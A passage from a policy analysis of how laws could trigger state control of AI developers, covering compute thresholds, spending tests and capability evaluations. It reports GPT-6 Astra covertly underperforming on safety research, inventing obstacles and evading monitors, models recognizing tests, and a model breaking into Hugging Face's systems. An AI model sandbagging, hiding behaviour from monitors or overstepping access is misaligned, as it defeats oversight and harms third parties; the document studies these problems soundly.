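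Cumulative counting can also take a model past the threshold when no single training run would. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then improves it in three rounds of 10^25 each. The total reaches 1.1×10^26 in the third round, possibly long after the public started using the first version. This is a minor nuisance if the threshold only triggers a reporting duty. If it triggered state control of the company, the developer would have a strong reason to call the third round a new model, and officials would have to decide whether it was one.

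### How quickly the number goes out of date

Compute became a popular proxy for capability because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources used in training and the errors a model makes. More compute, with suitable amounts of data and parameters, reduces those errors quite smoothly, but practical abilities improve less regularly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Performance rose sharply at about 2×10^22 operations. So even when methods stay the same, a legislator who sets a threshold of 10^26 operations does not know which dangerous abilities will appear just above or just below it.

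Methods do not stay the same. By combining many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach a given level. The time it takes for a capability to become ten times cheaper is then the value of t that solves

6^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 2.30 / 1.79 ≈ 1.29 years,

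or a little over 15 months. A capability that first appears at 10^26 operations would fall below 10^25 before most legislatures could pass an amendment. Older research, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites, found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. On that estimate the same tenfold fall takes about 30 months. The two figures differ by a factor of two in time, but either would make a threshold obsolete within a few years.

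Anthropic's figures suggest that some of the most capable models in the world fall below the 10^26 line and so would not be "frontier models" under California's definition. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that in many cases the total was considerably lower. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that these figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

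Compute is still relevant. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a claim about "most" Claude models allows for exceptions among the strongest. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. If an early version of Fable needed 3×10^26, and methods discovered since then cut the compute required to a third, matching it would still take about 10^26. These inputs are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A threshold that misses most good models may still catch the best one for a while, and it will catch the first model with a new ability more reliably than the copies that follow a year later.

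Kaplan also reported that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Vladimir_Nesov had put the initial training of one group of Claude models at about 3×10^26 operations, and in the thread considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that. Outsiders can show that a government has ignored or misapplied its own compute trigger only if they know how much compute was used. That number is objective and checkable, but at present most of the people who can check it work for the developer. A binding trigger would need an auditor with access to the records.

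In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock describe the general problem of laws that regulate a proxy to serve some further purpose and then fail because the proxy stops tracking that purpose, through careless drafting or a change in technology. Schauer's age limit for drivers is also over- and under-inclusive, but the relationship between age and good driving changes little over decades, while the relationship between compute and ability shifts every few months, mostly toward more ability from the same compute.

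Some dangerous models need little compute. When researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used a tiny fraction of the compute of the leading language models. This is why the Biden order had a separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower than the general one. Such thresholds help only in fields where someone has already identified the danger.

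### Stopping just short

A developer can avoid a compute trigger by training a little less. Because performance improves smoothly with compute on average, a run of 9.9×10^25 operations produces a model almost as good as a run of 10^26. At the sixfold annual rate, efficiency gains make up for a larger cut of 10 percent in about three weeks (ln(1/0.9) / ln 6 ≈ 0.06 years) and for a cut of 50 percent in less than five months.

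Developers have more reason to stay below a compute threshold when crossing it has more severe consequences. Few companies would redesign a training run to avoid filing a report, but many would do so to keep control of the company. A threshold that works well for reporting could therefore lead many developers to train models just below it if it triggered a severe intervention. Developers could also shift effort to whatever the statute doesn't count, for example by using more synthetic data or releasing a smaller model that does more computation at the time of use.

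If developers avoid the threshold by training smaller models than they otherwise would, the law has still slowed them down a little, which some supporters of compute thresholds would welcome. But a takeover trigger is meant to identify dangerous models, and it will identify hardly any if every developer can stay under it by accepting a few weeks' delay.

One response is to set limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. Loss falls whether the improvement comes from more compute or better algorithms, so algorithmic progress doesn't make such a limit outdated. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned of drawbacks.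 Reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming, doesn't affect pretraining loss, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still make its model far more capable. Loss is also harder to know in advance than compute, although researchers can forecast it.

### A first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only to select models for further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, proposes that the government require developers to test every model above a certain level of compute for dangerous capabilities, and restrict a model only on the basis of the test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly proposes using compute to pick out models for notification and closer examination, and using the results of that examination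 to inform decisions about safeguards.

The best argument for this arrangement is cost. Newsom had asked whether regulation should depend on the computations behind a model or on the "system's actual risks". Transformer replies that nobody can learn a model's actual risks without testing it, and that testing every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that obviously pose no threat, which many start-ups could not afford, though large companies could. Transformer adds that the other available filters are worse, because a model's number of users or demonstrated impact becomes known only after release, when it may be too late.

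David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, claims the opposite, that a fixed threshold will cover start-ups. Both claims can be right at different times, because as chips get cheaper, a threshold that once covered only the richest companies will cover much smaller ones. In 2017 only two models had used more than 10^23 operations, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counted over 200 by the time it was written. Transformer's defense therefore assumes the threshold will slowly rise, so that only a handful of developers ever have to comply.

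Rising chip performance and improving algorithms call for opposite corrections to the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more and more ordinary models cross 10^26 operations, which is a reason to raise it. But a dangerous ability also takes fewer and fewer operations as algorithms improve, which is a reason to lower it. If the number needed falls sixfold each year, a threshold meant to track one fixed ability would have to drop from 10^26 to about 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two. It would then cover many companies, most of whose models would be ordinary for their time.

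Legislators therefore have to decide what a compute threshold is for. If they want to find new and unknown dangers, they should raise it as the leading models use more compute. If they are worried about one known ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, they should lower it as that ability comes to require less compute. Transformer explicitly sets this question aside and considers only how to detect dangerous capabilities when they first emerge. There is still a good case for using a compute threshold for early detection, provided it is low enough to include the leading models. A threshold of 10^26 no longer reliably includes them.

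The filter argument also limits how severe an intervention compute can trigger. If officials count operations to decide which models to examine, the count alone cannot justify what they do after the examination. A model above the line may be harmless, and a minister who blocked it or took over its developer because of the count alone would be acting on a sign of danger that cheap tests could have confirmed or refuted.

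### Rewriting the number

The United States has already spent years trying to keep a computing threshold current. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers, measuring speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to some 50 countries, including China and Russia. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop for the general public, as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

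Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush announced five increases in the notification level, to 6,500, 12,500, 28,000, 85,000 and finally 190,000 MTOPS. The higher levels did not stop buyers from linking many uncontrolled machines into one powerful system. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops, and set the limit at 0.75.

Congress had tried to keep some control over these changes by delaying each increase by 180 days, later 60, so that it could object. But the delay meant that a new limit could be out of date on the day it took effect. Anyone setting an AI threshold would face the same choice between quick revision and outside scrutiny. Keeping the threshold current would also be harder, because it might need to move up or down, while the MTOPS limit only needed to rise.

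California chose the slower of two ways to update its threshold. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments replaced this power with an annual report to the Legislature. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to change the three definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

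The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple to apply, and whether people other than the developer can verify the result. It must also look at similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purpose. Predictability and outside verification, the first and third considerations, are also requirements of a binding trigger, but they may conflict with accuracy. A definition that took account of algorithmic efficiency would track ability better but would be harder for developers to calculate and for outsiders to verify.

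Other legislators have let regulators set the number. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let California's Government Operations Agency set compute thresholds from 2027, though the bill itself required the dollar amounts in its definition to be adjusted for inflation each year. In December 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

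A power to change the compute threshold brings back some discretion. Suppose a statute allows state control above 10^26 operations "or any other number the Secretary sets", and a company announces a remarkable model trained with 6×10^25. The Secretary could lower the threshold to 5×10^25 the following month to target that company. A Secretary who would rather not confront a national champion could just as easily raise the threshold above the compute used for its next model.

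Legislators can limit this without fixing the threshold permanently. They could apply a new threshold only to training runs that begin after its publication, restrict how far the threshold may move in a year, or require a larger majority for changes that affect the upper tiers. The first option protects developers from a change made after they have spent money on a run. But the new threshold would then not cover a dangerous model already in training, which people who mainly fear missing a danger will find unacceptable.

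An automatic formula for lowering the compute threshold would still leave discretion to whoever picks the estimate of algorithmic progress. A statute could, for example, lower the threshold each year at the measured rate of progress. If that rate is sixfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 falls to 2.8×10^24 after two years. If compute needs halve only every nine months, the threshold falls to 1.6×10^25, which is nearly six times higher. Both rates come from serious research, and the choice between them would decide whether many companies fell under the law.

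### Lines that follow the leader

A law can also define its threshold relative to the largest training run so far, so that the threshold moves without anyone revising it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The number of new models exceeding these fixed thresholds would also grow each year. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run to date would instead capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

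Epoch AI similarly concludes from its own projections of model counts that regulators using a compute threshold will have to handle a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A small expert staff that must examine every qualifying model can manage fifteen a year, but a total in the hundreds would force it to skim. Both forecasts rely on estimates of the compute used by existing models, and Kaplan's remark about overestimates suggests that the true numbers could be lower, at least for Claude models.

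A relative threshold loses some of the predictability that makes compute attractive as a trigger. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, which is 10^27 operations, and a developer plans a run of 3×10^26. The model is covered because the threshold is 10^26. If a rival then finishes a run of 5×10^27, the threshold rises to 5×10^26 and the model is no longer covered, although nothing about it has changed. The developer could not have known this when it started, particularly if the rival kept its plans secret. An unreliable public estimate of the largest run would also make the threshold wrong for every developer.

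A deeper objection to using a relative line for the upper rungs is that some model will always be over it. The largest model would be over the line even if every leading model were safe, and if ten companies had dangerous models, those using the least compute might fall below it. That is acceptable in a rule for choosing which models to test, where the aim is to use limited attention well, but it makes little sense in a condition for taking over a company.

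### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should mainly regulate AI developers as companies rather than individual models. It would cover developers that meet a criterion such as very high annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan belong to the company as a whole, including how well it protects its secrets, how it uses unreleased models internally, and how carefully its staff handle experiments. A definition that starts with one finished model deals poorly with these risks.

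A spending threshold is also harder to avoid than a compute limit on a single training run. A developer can split a project into smaller models or shift effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but it still has to pay for the chips and researchers, and the total appears in accounts that auditors already examine. Better algorithms do not bring a company below the threshold unless it chooses to spend less. The rule would exempt a start-up that trains one large model on a modest budget, which partly answers Sacks's objection to compute thresholds.

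Several laws and proposals mix precise rules with vague standards. SB 53 reserves some of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists training compute above 10^26, a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending and more than 500 employees in AI work, and adds a separate capability requirement. The Bonta-Becker bill aims at the five "fastest-moving" developers. The number is precise, but officials cannot rank developers until someone defines "fastest-moving".

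A revenue test could miss a developer with a very dangerous model, because a company can spend billions on research before it sells anything. A test based on research spending would catch that developer. Neither test would catch a small group that copied a leading model's abilities through distillation, or stole its weights, and then needed hardly any money to use them.

A company-based rule may well be better than a compute threshold for inspections and reporting, because it is stable and a developer can tell years ahead that it will apply. It is much less useful for deciding when to escalate to stronger state control. A large developer would meet a spending test every year, whether its latest model was harmless or could break into a power grid, so officials would have no more reason under the test to take control in one year than in another.

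## Capability tests as a trigger

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as break into a simulated network or help a novice plan laboratory work. A trigger based on one could distinguish a large developer's dangerous model from its harmless ones, which a spending test cannot do and a count of operations does badly. But it requires more decisions than those measures do to get from the danger that worries legislators to a number that an official can compare with a cut-off.

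### From a threat to an official finding

Suppose legislators fear that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital group's computers. No laboratory can test for that directly. Somebody has to decide which ability the criminals would need from a model, perhaps breaking into a defended network without expert help, and build a task that stands in for it. Testers have to get the model to do its best, score its attempts and compare the score with a cut-off. An official then decides whether the trigger has been met.

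Developers already use capability tests in roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company policies that tie decisions about development or release to test results for capabilities named in advance. For biological weapons, testers might ask novices to work through a simulated attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model helps.

| Link | What a rule can fix | What still needs judgement |
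|---|---|---|
| Threat | The kind and size of harm | Whether AI makes that harm much more likely |
| Capability | A written description | Whether attackers lack this ability now |
| Task | The network, the tools and the goal | Whether success carries over to real targets |
| Elicitation | Minimum time, money and tools | Whether a better attempt would have worked |
| Score | What counts as a success | Whether the model cheated or had seen the answer |
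| Cut-off | The number | Which number, given the cost of each mistake |
| Finding | Who decides, and by when | What to do with evidence that contradicts the score |

Legislators could write every entry in the middle column into a statute and still have a poor trigger, because most of the entries on the right concern whether the score means anything. They could also treat the score as evidence under a standard and leave the final decision to judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, takes this approach. Staff set "indicative thresholds" for automated tests beforehand, but the finding that a model has reached a capability level also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

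A trigger based on tests is also harder to predict than a compute threshold, because a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, finds that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company could therefore meet a cyber trigger with a model it built to write accounting software.

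### Ten successes in twenty runs

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so any score is a sample. Call the share of successes over a very large number of attempts the model's true rate. Suppose the law is meant to catch models with a true rate of at least 50 percent, and testers give each model 20 runs with a cut-off of 10 successes. For a model with a true rate of 40 percent, the chance of reaching the cut-off anyway is

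P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.4^k · 0.6^(20−k), summed from k = 10 to k = 20, ≈ 0.24.

The same formula, with other numbers, gives the rest of the table.

| True rate | Mistake | 10 in 20 | 50 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Caught, though below the line | 24% | 3% |
| 60% | Missed, though above it | 13% | 2% |

More runs reduce both mistakes, whereas moving the cut-off reduces one and increases the other. If the cut-off were 7 successes in 20 runs, testers would miss the 60 percent model less than 1 percent of the time, but they would wrongly flag the 40 percent model about 75 percent of the time.

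The law also has to deal with repeat tests. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of scoring below 10 on any one set of 20 runs. If its developer could commission five separate sets and submit the lowest score, the chance of escaping the trigger would rise to about 49 percent (1 − 0.8725^5). Requiring developers to register each test in advance and report every result would prevent this, and that requirement is easy to write as a rule.

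Capability tests often use small samples. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three runs out of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint (a version saved later in development) succeeded in 6 of 10. Only the later version would have met a cut-off of 5 in 10. It may well be better, but if the two were equally able and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, the later version would still get at least 6 of those 9 successes by chance about 18 percent of the time.

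How testers measure success matters as much as how often they test. The first Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps but finished the whole attack in only 30 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, exactly half, and never finished. Both models would have met a trigger set at half the steps on average, but neither would have met one that required finishing the attack in half of all attempts.

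Sampling error is the easiest problem on the chain to fix, at least for automated tests. In a harder AISI test later in 2026, the median successful run cost $168 in computing, so 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000, which is trivial compared with the consequences of controlling or failing to control an AI company. Trials with human novices are much harder to repeat a hundred times because each attempt takes a person's time.

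### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better tools, prompts, extra training or more time. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could get from a model by using its most capable settings, the best available software around it, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result of any single effort as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

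A success proves more than a failure, because it shows that the model can break into that particular network, while a model that fails may have been given too little time. AISI's April results show how many steps models completed as they spent more tokens, up to 100 million per attempt. AISI gave some older models fifteen runs at up to 10 million tokens but only five at the full 100 million. A regulator who wants comparable scores has to set the same token budget for every test, but an attacker with more money can exceed it.

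A time limit can decide whether a model meets the trigger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median times on that harder AISI network of 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Both models solved it in every run they completed. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its completed runs, but GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half. With a 50 percent cut-off, only GPT-6.2 Astra would then have been above the trigger.

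The law could reflect this asymmetry by treating a score above the cut-off as permanent proof of the capability, while a score below it would clear the model only for a few months or until someone publishes a better elicitation method. Developers would dislike a clearance that expires, but a failed test cannot justify a permanent one.

### Models that recognize tests or underperform

Recognizing a test may change how a model behaves. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often in its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, thought this made its own results much less useful. This problem is most damaging to tests of how a model chooses to behave. It affects capability tests less, because a model that hacks a network during a test has shown that it can, even if it knew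 it was being tested. The remaining worry for capability tests is that a model might recognize the test and do worse than it could.

OpenAI found something close to this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). It gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, one version presented as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version, without saying it was holding back. Staff had also seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

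The study shows that a leading model can perform below its ability without being prompted to, and evade the systems meant to detect this, but not that any model has lowered its score on a test of dangerous capabilities or tried to stay under a threshold. The tasks were research work, and OpenAI thinks the model should arguably have openly refused many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Astra also scored very highly on OpenAI's hacking tests, so it hid little, if any, of that ability.

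Still, a drop of the same proportion would make a capability trigger unreliable. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 60 percent performed at 10/16 of its ability, or 37.5 percent. Testers who required 10 successes in 20 runs would miss the capability about 82 percent of the time instead of 13 percent. If they required 50 in 100, they would miss it more than 99 percent of the time, because extra runs only make the estimate of the lowered rate more accurate.

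Monitoring offers limited protection against a model that deliberately underperforms. MindStudio reports that monitors rarely caught Astra when researchers asked it to give worse answers and hide the fact. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card (the safety report it publishes with a model) that evaluators would probably miss a model that did this on its own. OpenAI's framework recommends either elicitation that overcomes deliberate underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. The upper estimate is a judgement, and a better option may be the method that exposed the gap, which is to give the model the same task under several descriptions, only some of which look like a safety test, and use the highest score. A law could require this method, though it would fail against a model that recognized every version as a test.

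### Tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that staff also worried about contamination, the possibility that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. They built a replacement from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A statute that named ExploitBench would therefore have needed an amendment that summer.

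Saturation, when every leading model passes a test, doesn't matter for a single trigger that a model has already met. It does matter for an escalation ladder, because the test can't separate the models that call for inspectors from those that call for stronger measures. Testers then have to build harder tests, and they are falling behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

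A test's difficulty also affects whether a model meets the trigger. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium, 39 percent of the Hard and none of the Elite. With a 50 percent cut-off, it would have met the trigger only on the Easy set. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, which suggests that experts' labels do not reliably match what is difficult for a model. A legislature therefore could not safely assume that requiring a "hard" test would set a high threshold.

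### The words in OpenAI's "Critical" level

The most closely documented case of a model reaching a capability threshold is Astra, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can discover and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

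Some of these words call for little more than observation. An exploit is "functional" if it runs, and logs can show whether a person helped. Others need judgement:

- "Many" has no number. In OpenAI's own assessment Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer behind it, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. It also used two unknown flaws during the V8 tests. Someone had to decide that this was enough.
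- "Hardened" covers anything from a laptop with current updates to a military network.
- "Critical" systems could mean power stations, or any software that a great many people depend on, such as a browser.
- "All severity levels" could require a success at each level, or only the most serious ones on the assumption that the rest are easier.
- "Novel" depends on how much an attack may borrow from earlier ones. Nearly all attacks borrow something.

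*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called the High cyber threshold vague and said the Critical one sounded extremely high. But on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and on September 1 it concluded that the model had reached that level.

### The Zero Energy result

Three months later, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provided outside evidence. It describes a test of whether models could find a route into a network where nobody had planted one. Earlier cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for attackers to practice on, had contained a weak path for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a new range, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

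GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats this as a rapid advance since April, when only one model had passed The Last Ones, a test with a much weaker network. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

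Sampling error hardly matters here, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would win 12 out of 12 less than one time in twenty. The test conditions matter more, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start. Thesis9 concludes that the result marks a big jump in ability but does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company's network.

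Testing with safeguards switched off is right if the law is about what a model can do, since a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, but wrong if the law is about the danger of the product on sale. The lack of defenders limits what we can infer about well-guarded companies, but many real networks have nobody watching them at night. The setup error is the condition a developer's lawyers would seize on. If a statute prescribed the starting access, the error would void the test, even if most experts thought the model would have got in anyway. AISI, which did not have to apply such a rule, judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

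### What the rating obliged OpenAI to do

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written the Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

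A partial slowdown followed in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, along with isolated test environments and monitoring of the model whenever it acted as an agent. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, for a different reason. During a test, another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller ones continued.

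OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking functions. The company had therefore already decided that it met the condition for continuing when it made the formal finding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the framework was under revision. At the end of September, the company was still working on a document to codify the new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

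The threshold did change what OpenAI did. The company slowed its most valuable project, at what it described as great cost, because of a finding it could have delayed. But no outsider could have shown that OpenAI had broken its rule, because OpenAI itself decided when the model crossed the threshold, what the Critical standard was and whether its safeguards met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, had predicted this difficulty. It judged the policy not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that safeguards worked.

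The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A government would be tempted by the same exception if the rival were foreign. The requirement to announce the change is the part most worth copying.

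Thresholds also need people to apply them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that it had done so in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic met the same difficulty earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, linked capability thresholds to increasingly strict sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASL). In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled this out for previous models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, and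 called the step precautionary.

OpenAI's August announcement about Astra used almost the same test. Both companies acted because they could not rule out a capability, which makes sense when acting means better security and stricter filters. The same condition would be a very broad basis for state control of a company. A failed test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so officials could say of nearly any leading model that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, and the trigger would barely limit them. A legislature could allow testing or inspectors on the basis of doubt but require a demonstrated capability for stronger measures.

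In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and that a company acting alone may be unable to put some of the strictest protections in place. It also gave as a reason that models had come close to the capability thresholds and its tests could not show whether they had crossed them.

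Critics answered that a promise to stop matters most when rivals are pressing ahead. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was the right level for that model, but thought the company's process for deciding was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for a later model.

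Of the two reasons, the argument from competition supports a state trigger, because a law can bind all the developers within a country at once, though not those abroad. The argument from measurement counts against any trigger that depends on a clear moment of crossing, whoever applies it. If Anthropic, with full access to its own model, could not tell whether the model had crossed the line, an official would find it no easier to tell.

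Outsiders have even less evidence to work with. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the company's case relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Readers of either document must trust the assessors, and a court reviewing a trigger would need access to the evidence the assessors saw.

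### Several measures at once

Anthropic's latest proposals no longer rely on a single number. In December 2026, Kaplan responded to OpenAI's idea of common limits on pretraining loss by comparing loss with an index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, which should have made it the stronger model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

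Developers could also shift the loss figure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Kaplan's third worry is that a cap on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model's abilities.

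Kaplan therefore proposes tracking general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Anthropic also offers to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Measuring evasion is especially useful for a trigger because a model that can hide its actions from monitors may also be able to hide its ability from testers. If a model does well at evasion, a law could lower the cut-off on every other test.

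Adding measures makes the trigger harder to game but also more difficult to write. If general capability rises while evasion stays flat, someone has to decide whether that is enough, and Montana's judges objected to just such a list of factors without weights. Legislators could supply the weights or let any one measure suffice. The second option is simple, but it catches more harmless models with each measure they add. Neither company has specified the numbers yet. OpenAI wants the first shared limit to depend on how well people can monitor a model, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has not set the exact threshold or said how a developer would pass the check.

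## Expected harm as a trigger: bills before the US Congress

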